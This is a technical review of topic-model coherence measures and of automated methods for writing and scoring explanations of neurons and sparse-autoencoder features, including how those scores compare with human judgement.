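In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine (2021) compared LDA with MetaLDA, a model for short texts that uses word embeddings, on tweets about Australian politics. Four experts from across the political spectrum tried to write a label for each topic, which is closer to what a researcher does with a topic model than rating topics or finding intruders.

No coherence measure predicted how many of the experts could label a topic, or whether their labels agreed. The list *red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron* had the ninth-highest NPMI of the sixty topics in its model, and the experts could not label it. The experts labelled one topic "Gun control" from its top words, which included "gun", "control" and "law", but when two of them read the tweets that belonged most strongly to the topic, the tweets were about a law on foreign interference.

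Which model scored higher depended on how Doogan and Buntine averaged the scores. MetaLDA had higher NPMI than LDA over the best 20% or 50% of topics but lower NPMI over all of them, so a developer could have reported either model as better.

With only four experts, the count of successful labels is a coarse measure, and tweets are unusual texts. A better reference collection might help, since NPMI based on Australian news articles was strongly related to how well the labels for words and tweets matched. But this held for only a quarter of the LDA topics and was one of many comparisons. Using expert judges did not restore the agreement between coherence measures and human judgments, and the measures failed for ordinary LDA as well. The problem is therefore not limited to neural models, and validation on news and encyclopedia articles does not carry over to every kind of text or task.

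Prouteau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with their philosophy students. Of six models, Top2Vec had the highest $C_v$ (0.72 to 0.80), but people found only 69% of the intruders in its topics, the lowest share. BERTopic had the second-lowest $C_v$ (0.52 to 0.62), and people found 90% of its intruders, the highest share. Correcting for how close in meaning the intruders were to the topics did not change the ranking of the models. The study had only five judges and wide margins of error, but Top2Vec clearly did worse than the best models.

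Both Top2Vec and BERTopic use embeddings, so embeddings alone can't explain the contrast. One possible reason is that Top2Vec picks the words closest to the centre of a cluster in the embedding space, while BERTopic picks words by how often they occur in the cluster's documents.

Top2Vec did best on another test, in which the students had to say whether eight words came from one topic or two similar ones. Its topics were easy to tell apart even though their words were less coherent, and no single score would have shown both.

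A model can also have good word lists and still sort documents badly, or sort them differently on each run. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) tested for both problems in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, with a focus on content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. They labeled each document with its most probable topic and measured how well these labels matched human categories. They also measured how stable each model's estimates were. Neural topic models did worse than an established classical model on both measures. Combining several runs of a model gave better results than the individual runs.

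### Language models as judges of topics

A language model can judge a topic's words much as a person does, without using counts from a reference collection. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 300 topics from the 2021 study, with instructions much like those for the human judges. The table shows how each automated score correlated with human judgement. The last column shows how well people agreed with one another, which is roughly the best a score could be expected to achieve. For NPMI and $C_v$, the team used the best of several settings, which slightly inflates their correlations.

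| Task | Collection | NPMI | $C_v$ | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | *New York Times* | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Rating | Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Intrusion | *New York Times* | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Intrusion | Wikipedia | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

ChatGPT's ratings were clearly better than the older measures and close to the human limit. On word intrusion, however, it did no better than NPMI. It found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but it succeeded on different topics than people did. The averages alone would have suggested that ChatGPT could replace the human judges.

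ChatGPT's ratings of word lists were also a poor guide to the number of topics. Stammbach and colleagues fitted LDA with between 20 and 400 topics and checked how well each version's grouping of documents matched categories that people had already assigned. The ratings did not correlate with this match. Agreement between document labels did correlate with it, when ChatGPT labelled the ten most typical documents of each topic and the team measured how often the labels within a topic agreed.

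The word-list tests nevertheless became a common way to evaluate new models. *S2WTM* (2025), for example, introduces a neural topic model that ranked first on GPT-4's ratings, which the paper uses as a stand-in for human interpretability. *Objectifying the Subjective* found that such ratings missed differences in how people interpreted topics. GPT gave a topic about parsing 2.8 to 3 out of 3, although users agreed relatively poorly about it. Four other topics all got the top rating, but users interpreted them in different ways.

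The two word-list tests can also rank models differently. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) applied both to 90 topic models on each of three collections. The language model's ratings and its intrusion results correlated at 0.68, 0.60 and 0.51, well below the roughly 0.9 found for the human versions in 2014. The comparison is rough because the 2014 figure is based on different models and statistics. Still, a developer who uses a language model as the judge may choose a different topic model depending on the test.

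Other researchers have had language models judge documents as well as words. In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024), a language model and a topic model each produce keywords for the same document, and the topic model scores well if the two sets of keywords are similar. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topics from the features of sparse autoencoders, has a language model read a document and choose which of two topic models describes it better. It combines these choices into a rating for each topic model, and the ratings agreed strongly with those based on human choices.

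*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison with people. Judges read seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic and wrote a label for it. They then scored seven more documents on how well each fitted the label, and ranked them. A topic did well if the judges' scores put the documents in the same order as the topic model had. The team applied this test to 48 topics from LDA and two newer models, on Wikipedia articles and summaries of American bills, with at least three reliable judges per topic. LDA, by then about twenty years old, did at least as well as the newer models.

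NPMI did not help predict which topics would do well, and its rank correlations with the human results were between −0.18 and 0.01. When language models were given the same test as the people, the larger ones reached correlations of 0.20 to 0.51 on Wikipedia and 0.19 to 0.34 on the bills. These figures are low, but a single human judge's correlations with the other judges' results were also low, at 0.34 to 0.41 on Wikipedia and 0.09 to 0.18 on the bills. On individual documents, most of the larger models were at least as close to the other judges as a randomly chosen person was.

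By this standard, a language model can replace one crowdworker. Hoyle and colleagues note that this is still a limitation, because disagreement among several people strongly suggests a poor topic, and a substitute for one person cannot show that disagreement.

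## How explanations of neurons and features are written and scored

Unlike a topic, a neuron or an SAE feature has no list of top words for a judge to read, so it needs an explanation first. In a 2023 project that Cammarata began at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and a program could compare the predictions with the real activations without human judgment.

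Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE features and made it much cheaper. The basic steps have stayed the same. Researchers collect texts that activate a feature and show some of them to a language model, the explainer, which writes the explanation. They then build a test from activating and non-activating texts, and a language model, the scorer, uses the explanation to take it. Most of the choices within these steps are conventions that differ between papers.

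### Collecting and choosing the texts

The pipeline starts by running the model over a large collection of text and recording every activation. Only features that activate somewhere in that text can be explained. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B never activated. With a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, the share fell to 1%. An average score for a dictionary therefore covers only the features that the chosen texts activated.

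The table compares three setups. The 2023 column gives Bills and colleagues' choices as described in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). The 2024 column is from Paulo and colleagues, and the 2026 column gives the detection setup in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

| Choice | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
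|---|---|---|---|
| Texts searched | 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens | 10 million tokens, in blocks of 256 | 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens |
| Shown to the explainer | 5 strongest | 40, from weak to strong | 10 strongest |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini Flash |
| Test texts | Strongest and random | 100 activating, from weak to strong, and 100 non-activating | 10 strongest and 10 non-activating |
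| Scorer | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini Flash |

Showing the explainer only the texts that activate a feature most strongly tends to produce narrow explanations. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got an explanation about buffers (things that separate or protect). When they gave the explainer texts from the whole range of activations, its explanation also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrow explanation scored 0.74 on detection (defined below), and the wider one scored 0.93.

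Sampling from the whole range can also go wrong. Another feature's strongest texts were about food and leftovers, and an explanation based on them scored 0.89. When the explainer saw texts from the whole range, it missed this pattern and wrote a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely above guessing. On average, sampling from the whole range still did slightly better. This advantage was visible only because the test included weakly activating texts, which revealed what explanations based only on the strongest texts had missed.

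### Writing the explanation

The 2023 prompt listed every token next to its activation, including zeros. Lee and colleagues found that this took 2,338 tokens per neuron on average and made the text hard to follow. Their simplest replacement, the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations, took 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this format raised the average simulation score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference.

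Paulo and colleagues also show the explainer each example's text whole, with markers around the active tokens and the activation strengths listed after it, and ask for a short description of the common pattern. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, but using 60 brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help noticeably either. Using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the explainer instead of the 70B version lowered the median to 0.70, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, scored about the same as the 70B version.

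None of their scores accounts for an explanation's length, although they believe shorter explanations are generally more useful. A long, hedged explanation can therefore score as well as a short one that a person would find easier to use.

### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer receives the explanation and a text, and predicts the activation at every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$, over all tokens $t$ of all the test texts together:

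$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged, as Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

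Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of texts may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, and this mixture became the standard. Paulo and colleagues point out that it introduces bias, because strongly activating texts are far more common in the test than in ordinary text. Researchers accept this bias because an unbiased sample would have to be much larger.

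The GPT-4 scores from 2023 were mostly low. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that "the vast majority" scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report an average of 0.147 for layer 10 neurons. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 in Chen's sample of 400 neurons. Scores also fell in deeper layers and in larger models.

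An explanation can score low because the neuron has no simple pattern, the explainer missed the pattern, or the scorer failed to apply a good explanation. Paulo and colleagues found evidence of scorer failure when they gave two scorers the same explanations of SAE features. The median simulation score was 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Bills and colleagues did not regard correlation as the ideal test. Atkinson and Feucht describe their gold standard, ablation scoring, in which the researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model is running and measure how much its output changes:

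$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, s),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, \mu),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal next-token probabilities on text $x$, $m(x,s)$ is its probabilities with the simulated activations, and $m(x,\mu)$ is its probabilities when the neuron's activation is fixed at its average. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they preserve it no better than the average does. This score took too much compute for routine use, and the team found correlation a reasonable substitute.

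### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation puts too much emphasis on predicting how strongly an SAE feature activates. A feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is active.

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five shuffled texts, and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether the text fits the explanation. The detection score is the share of correct answers. With $M$ texts, $y_i$ for the truth about text $i$ and $\hat y_i$ for the scorer's answer,

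$$\text{detection score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat y_i = y_i\right)$$

Accuracy works best with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, because otherwise a scorer could do well by always giving the more common answer. The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating texts the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating texts it rejects. Van der Ben and colleagues instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals balanced accuracy when the answers are yes or no.

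Fuzzing applies the same calculation to individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. The feature is active on the marked tokens in a positive item but not in a negative one, where the text normally doesn't activate the feature at all.

Random guessing scores 0.5 on both fuzzing and detection. When Paulo and colleagues gave features randomly chosen explanations, the median score was 0.51, compared with 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection for the real explanations. A detection score of 0.74 is therefore about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and it can't be compared directly with a simulation score of 0.3.

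The main attraction of the new scores was their price. The table gives the team's estimates for testing 100,000 explanations on 100 texts each.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

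A simulation that gets the scorer's probabilities for every position in a single pass takes less compute than one that works token by token. Companies that sell access to the strongest closed models don't usually provide these probabilities, so anyone who wants such a model as the scorer has to use the token-by-token version.

Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation but only partly agree with it. Over 800 explanations, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation, and detection had 0.44. This makes sense, because simulation and fuzzing both depend on finding the right token, while detection depends on finding the right kind of text. Detection and fuzzing correlated with each other at 0.73.

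### One feature and three explanations

Suppose a feature is active on the word "strike" when the word refers to workers stopping work. The test uses ten texts of ten tokens each. Five are activating texts, two about rail workers and three about teachers, nurses and dockers, and the other five are non-activating. The feature has an activation of 8 on "strike" in each activating text and 0 on every other token, so it is active on five of the 100 tokens.

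The explainer might write "the word 'strike' in the sense of stopping work", which is correct, or "the word 'strike'", which is too broad, or "strikes by rail workers", which is too narrow. Suppose also that the scorer applies each explanation literally, predicting 8 wherever it fits and 0 elsewhere.

The result depends on the five non-activating texts. Random ones will probably be about recipes, football or tax, without the word "strike". Harder ones might mention an air strike, a lightning strike, or striking a match. With only two possible values, the correlation depends just on the number of tokens $N$, the number of active tokens $A$, the number $P$ that the scorer predicts to be active, and the number $H$ that it gets right among those:

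$$r = \frac{N H - A P}{\sqrt{A(N-A)\,P(N-P)}}$$

For the broad explanation and the harder texts, $P$ is 10 and $H$ is 5, so

$$r = \frac{100 \times 5 - 5 \times 10}{\sqrt{5 \times 95 \times 10 \times 90}} \approx 0.69$$

| Explanation | Simulation, random texts | Simulation, harder texts | Detection, random texts | Detection, harder texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
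| Too broad | 1.00 | 0.69 | 100% | 50% |
| Too narrow | 0.62 | 0.62 | 70% | 70% |

With random texts, the broad explanation gets full marks on both scores, although it is wrong about every air strike. With the harder texts, the two scores rank the bad explanations differently. Detection ranks the broad one last because that explanation accepts all five non-activating texts. Simulation ranks the narrow one last because it misses three of the five active tokens, whereas the broad one's five false alarms are a small share of the 95 inactive tokens. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, describes this as a bias towards recall, meaning that covering the activating texts raises an explanation's simulation score more than covering other texts lowers it.

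Fuzzing can miss the flaw in the broad explanation even with the harder texts. Suppose the code marks one random token in each of them. In a sentence about an air strike, the mark will usually land on another word, such as "port", and the scorer will correctly answer that "port" doesn't fit "the word 'strike'". Only one mark in ten will land on "strike" itself, so the broad explanation would still score 95% on average.

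### Where the non-activating texts come from

The random texts in the example are typical. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text is unlikely to contain the word that activates the feature. A test that uses random texts therefore cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context. They expect the problem to grow as dictionaries get larger and features become more specific.

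The paper suggests taking the non-activating texts from similar features, with similarity measured by the angle between the directions the features add to the reconstruction. It cites work in which a significant share of existing explanations failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours, though those explanations could still have scored well against random texts.

Harder texts are taken from other features, and someone has to decide how similar those features should be. The same explanation scores lower when they are more similar. This is a particular problem when comparing dictionaries. A large dictionary may have separate features for rail strikes and teachers' strikes, while a small one has a single feature for both. Taking texts from each feature's nearest neighbour would then give the large dictionary a harder test.

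### Embedding and surprisal scores

Embedding scoring does without a scorer that can follow instructions. A small model computes an embedding for each whole text, rather than for single words, and another for the explanation, phrased as a search request. The cosine similarity $s$ between the two says how well a text matches. The score is the probability that a random activating text matches better than a random non-activating one. With $n_+$ activating texts $i$ and $n_-$ non-activating texts $j$, and ignoring ties,

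$$\text{embedding score} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\left(s_i > s_j\right)$$

This score is again the AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring 100,000 features costs about $50, and a much larger embedding model did not give significantly better scores. However, the rank correlation with simulation scores was only 0.28. Paulo and colleagues suggest using the method for quick trials and for separating clearly bad explanations from good ones.

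In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) drop the explanation and compare the texts with each other. They take a new text with embedding $q$ and check whether it is closer to $n$ activating texts $e_i^+$ than to $n$ non-activating texts $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

For an activating text, $\Delta$ should be positive. Most results were close to chance, and even for the strongest tenth of activations the AUC was only 0.64 to 0.70, probably because the embedding describes the whole text while the feature may respond to a single token. The same paper introduces the intruder score, which also doesn't require a written explanation of the feature.

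Surprisal scoring measures whether an explanation makes a text easier to predict. For a text $x$ and an explanation $z$, it takes the difference

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should help more with activating texts than with others, and the score is once more the AUC. Its rank correlation with simulation was just 0.15.

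### Rubric scores and purity

A rubric score is a grade. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used one in 2024 for features of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Paulo and Belrose describe it, a language model sees an explanation next to a text and its activations, and rates how relevant the explanation is. Paulo and colleagues gave people a similar scale with four steps, from an explanation unrelated to the text up to one that describes the activation of the tokens. A feature's score is the average rating $g_i$ over $n$ texts:

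$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Unlike the other scores, a rubric can give partial credit for an explanation that is nearly right. But if the rater sees only activating texts, it has no direct evidence that an explanation is too broad. For example, "the word 'strike'" would fit all five activating texts above.

Purity comes from *FADE* (2025), a set of four scores by Bruno Puri and colleagues. It reverses the roles in detection by taking the explanation as given and testing how well the feature fits it. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2, according to how clearly it expresses the concept in the explanation, and the researchers discard the unclear cases rated 1. They then sort the remaining texts by how strongly the feature was active, strongest first, and calculate the average precision:

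$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{k \in C} \frac{c_k}{k}$$

$C$ contains the ranks of the $n_c$ texts that express the concept, and $c_k$ is the number of such texts among the top $k$. In the invented example, if the two texts about rail workers ranked first and third by activation, the narrow explanation would have a purity of (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If they ranked fourth and fifth, its purity would be (1/4 + 2/5)/2, or about 0.33. So purity, unlike detection, depends on the order of the activations.

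The broad explanation would get a perfect purity of 1 with either set of non-activating texts, because every text that activates the feature contains the word "strike". Purity alone is therefore not enough, so *FADE* also includes responsiveness, which measures how the feature reacts when the concept is present. To measure clarity, the researchers have a language model write new texts from the explanation and check whether these activate the feature more than random texts do. The remaining score, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the model's output. In the *FADE* experiments, a single score, such as simulation, was often incomplete or misleading on its own.

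### When scores disagree about one explanation

Paulo and colleagues examined individual features of Gemma 2 9B on which the scores disagreed most. One was active on words like "is" in formal sentences, and its explanation began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" was easy to identify as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because these verbs appear in nearly every text and so don't help identify the texts that activate the feature.

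Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked links from marked words that weren't links. In simulation, it had to work out which part of each address activated the feature, which the explanation didn't specify.

A feature that responded to the word "plus" and similar connectives showed the reverse pattern. Its explanation scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding similarity. The texts were about potato bread, comic books and installation costs, and shared only that word. Which of these explanations is "good" depends on whether the reader wants to know which tokens activate the feature or what kind of text it appears in. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend reporting more than one score.

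### Scores and models in use in 2025 and 2026

Detection has become the usual score for comparing dictionaries. SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, uses a version of detection as its "automated interpretability score". In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculated this score for 90 SAEs with 1,000 features each. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text explanations with a structured language, reports detection along with the four *FADE* scores. Van der Ben and colleagues cover simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

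Small or older models often write and score the explanations, because a large dictionary requires many calls. Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers and used only Gemini Flash as a scorer. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has offered Claude 4.5 Haiku as an explainer. Its page for OpenAI's 2023 prompt lists explanations by GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. According to Chen, the fuzzing scores stored on the site for a GPT-2 dictionary came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Chen also ran simulations with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answer options instead of writing text.

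Scores with the same name can come from different procedures. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a token-by-token procedure, but in the prompt they print, they ask the scorer for one number per text. Their average simulation scores for Pythia-160M, a small open model, ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections, about twice the median of 0.29 to 0.33 that Paulo and colleagues found for Gemma features. The models and dictionaries also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the features and how much from the way the researchers prompted the scorer.

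## How the automated scores have been compared with human judgement

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard for interpretability and consider a language model's judgements valid only if they correlate strongly with people's. By that standard, the case for automated scores depends on a few experiments. The recent ones that report a correlation each cover 30 to 56 features, and few of them gave people the same task.

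### Ranking and grading explanations

Bills and colleagues made the first comparison in 2023, as part of OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL. They showed people several explanations of the same neuron and asked them to rank them by how well each fit the neuron's activations in sample texts. People tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently when the gap between scores was larger.

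This supports using the score to choose between explanations of one neuron. It is weaker support for comparing different neurons, since nobody judged whether an explanation scoring 0.5 for one neuron is more informative than one scoring 0.3 for another. The team also had contractors write explanations, and these scored poorly in absolute terms too, so GPT-4's writing was probably not the main reason for the low scores. But the team used the same simulator to score both sets, and it could have given good explanations low scores regardless of who wrote them.

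In 2024, Paulo and colleagues asked people to grade explanations of SAE features on a four-step scale. The people judged how well an explanation described a text, while the automated scorer had to pick out activating texts or tokens. Paulo and Belrose mention this mismatch when they note that agreement with people was lower in that study than in their own later test. The two tasks can easily give different results. Someone who already knows where a feature is active may accept a vague explanation such as "common verbs in formal writing", although it would hardly help anyone predict the activations.

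### Blinded ratings of features

Other researchers had people rate features directly, to test whether a new kind of SAE produces more interpretable ones. For example, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared standard SAEs with gated SAEs, which separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strongly. Five people rated 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which kind of SAE each feature came from. They looked for an explanation of each feature's behaviour, especially in the texts that activated it most strongly, wrote down any they found, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

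The analysis paired each Gated feature with a standard one from the same model, layer and rater, so that a strict rater could not bias the comparison. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, but could not say whether Gated features are better. The experiment had 171 pairs and would have needed roughly 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% level.

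JumpReLU SAEs, also from 2024, set a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. Their developers used much the same study design, with five raters who each judged whether one feature from each of 81 SAEs was mostly about one thing. The 405 ratings were split equally between JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs (TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features), and the results were similar for all three types.

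The developers also scored features automatically. Gemini Flash wrote explanations for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, then used them to simulate the features' activations. The average simulation score was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, although scores varied much more within each design than between the two.

These results are compatible, but there were too few human ratings to confirm or contradict such a small difference. With 135 ratings per design, the difference between two designs in their share of "yes" answers has a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points. The automated comparison used about 50,000 features per design, enough to detect a difference too small for a reader to notice. However, Gemini simulated activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanation, so an explanation that fit only those texts would not have scored lower.

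Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for a larger difference, between features and neurons, in Pythia-70M. They showed raters the texts that activated each feature or neuron and the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched it off. The raters described each unit and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. Some units were chosen at random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task, either subject-verb agreement or classifying biographies by profession.

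| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most influential for verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most influential for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

People found features easier to interpret than neurons, with random features averaging 20 points higher than random neurons. But the choice of features mattered even more, since the biography features averaged 29 points higher than random features.

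Marks and colleagues recruited their raters from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, although they call them crowdworkers. They expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. Even these raters often labelled a feature by subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns. A person can therefore rate a feature as highly interpretable and still misunderstand it.

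None of these rating studies compares a person's rating of a feature with an automated score for the same feature, so they are evidence about SAEs and only indirectly about the scores.

### Finding the text that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose gave people and language models the same test, which adapts word intrusion to whole texts. The evaluator sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates a different feature instead. Markers highlight the active tokens in the four texts and about as many random tokens in the intruder. The evaluator has to pick the intruder without seeing an explanation of the feature.

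For a feature that represents "strike" in the sense of stopping work, the four activating texts might be about nurses, dockers, teachers and rail workers, each with "strike" highlighted, and the intruder might be a camera review with "lens" highlighted. A reader can find the intruder without putting the pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose wanted this because they doubt that every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits into a short phrase. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp intuitively when it is active. Leaving out the explainer also prevents a bad explanation from lowering the score of a good feature.

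All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ordered by strength. The intruder score is the evaluator's accuracy, averaged over these ten levels. If the evaluator answers $n_q$ questions at level $q$ and gets $c_q$ of them right,

$$\text{intruder score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{q=1}^{10}\frac{c_q}{n_q}$$

Random guessing would score 0.2. Paulo and Belrose were the human evaluators themselves. They tested 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, with 10 to 20 questions for most features. They mixed the questions so that the same feature rarely came up several times in a row.

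Human accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. It was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. So people, or at least experts on SAEs, could recognise the pattern in most features without an explanation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions per feature, and its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. This is about as high as the design allows. With 15 questions, a person whose true accuracy on a feature is 65% will commonly score between 50% and 80%. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (a guess that fits the reported spread), this noise would limit the correlation to about 0.9 even if people and Claude found the same features easy.

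Agreement with people depended on the model. Gemini Flash 2.0's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's, nearly as high as Claude's, and QwQ 32B and Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.78 and 0.77. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama reached only 0.64. It found just 27% of the intruders, so most of its answers were probably guesses. The four larger models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, higher than any of them did with people. They may share tendencies that people don't have, or they may have agreed more because they answered more questions than the people did, which made their scores less noisy.

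People usually did better than Claude. Paulo and Belrose take this as good news because it suggests that the models don't rely on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But people may also have done better because they could begin to remember a feature after answering up to 20 questions about it, while each question was new to Claude. Mixing the questions reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

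In a smaller check, two people answered 3 to 5 questions about each of 40 features. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. If only the second person had taken part in the main experiment, the result could have looked much weaker.

For the same 56 features, human intruder accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection, two scores that depend on a written explanation. Paulo and Belrose measured both scores as F1, which combines the share of active items found with the share of positive answers that are right. The 0.50 is worrying because detection is the usual score for comparing dictionaries. However, part of the gap between detection and human accuracy must come from differences in the task. The people saw the active tokens highlighted, as a scorer does in fuzzing but not in detection,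 and they did not have to rely on a language model's explanation. The result shows that detection is a poor substitute for this human test, but not whether the explainer, the scorer or the missing highlights were responsible.

Paulo and Belrose also used the test to find out whether a feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. In this version, all five texts activate the feature, but one activates it at a different level from the rest. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time. It found a strong one among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If most features had a single meaning and were either on or off, the model should have scored close to 20% in both cases. A person who has seen only the texts that activate a feature most strongly may therefore misjudge what its weaker activations mean.

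### Human checks on newer pipelines

Researchers who build a new SAE or explainer now often include a small human check to justify using a language model as the judge. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify features as low-level, high-level or undiscernible, and to rate their interpretability from 1 to 5. They gave people the same texts and instructions for 100 features. People and GPT-4o put nearly the same percentage of features in each category, and most of their ratings differed by less than two points.

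Both results are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. If people and GPT-4o each called 60 of 100 features low-level and 40 high-level, their percentages would match exactly, but they could still disagree about as many as 80 of the features. The ratings for this SAE also averaged above 4.4 out of 5, and a judge who always answered 4 would be within one point of anyone who answered 3, 4 or 5. The rival designs scored between about 3.7 and 4.0 in several settings, so the gaps between designs were also less than a point. Shi and colleagues don't report a correlation, which would have been more informative.

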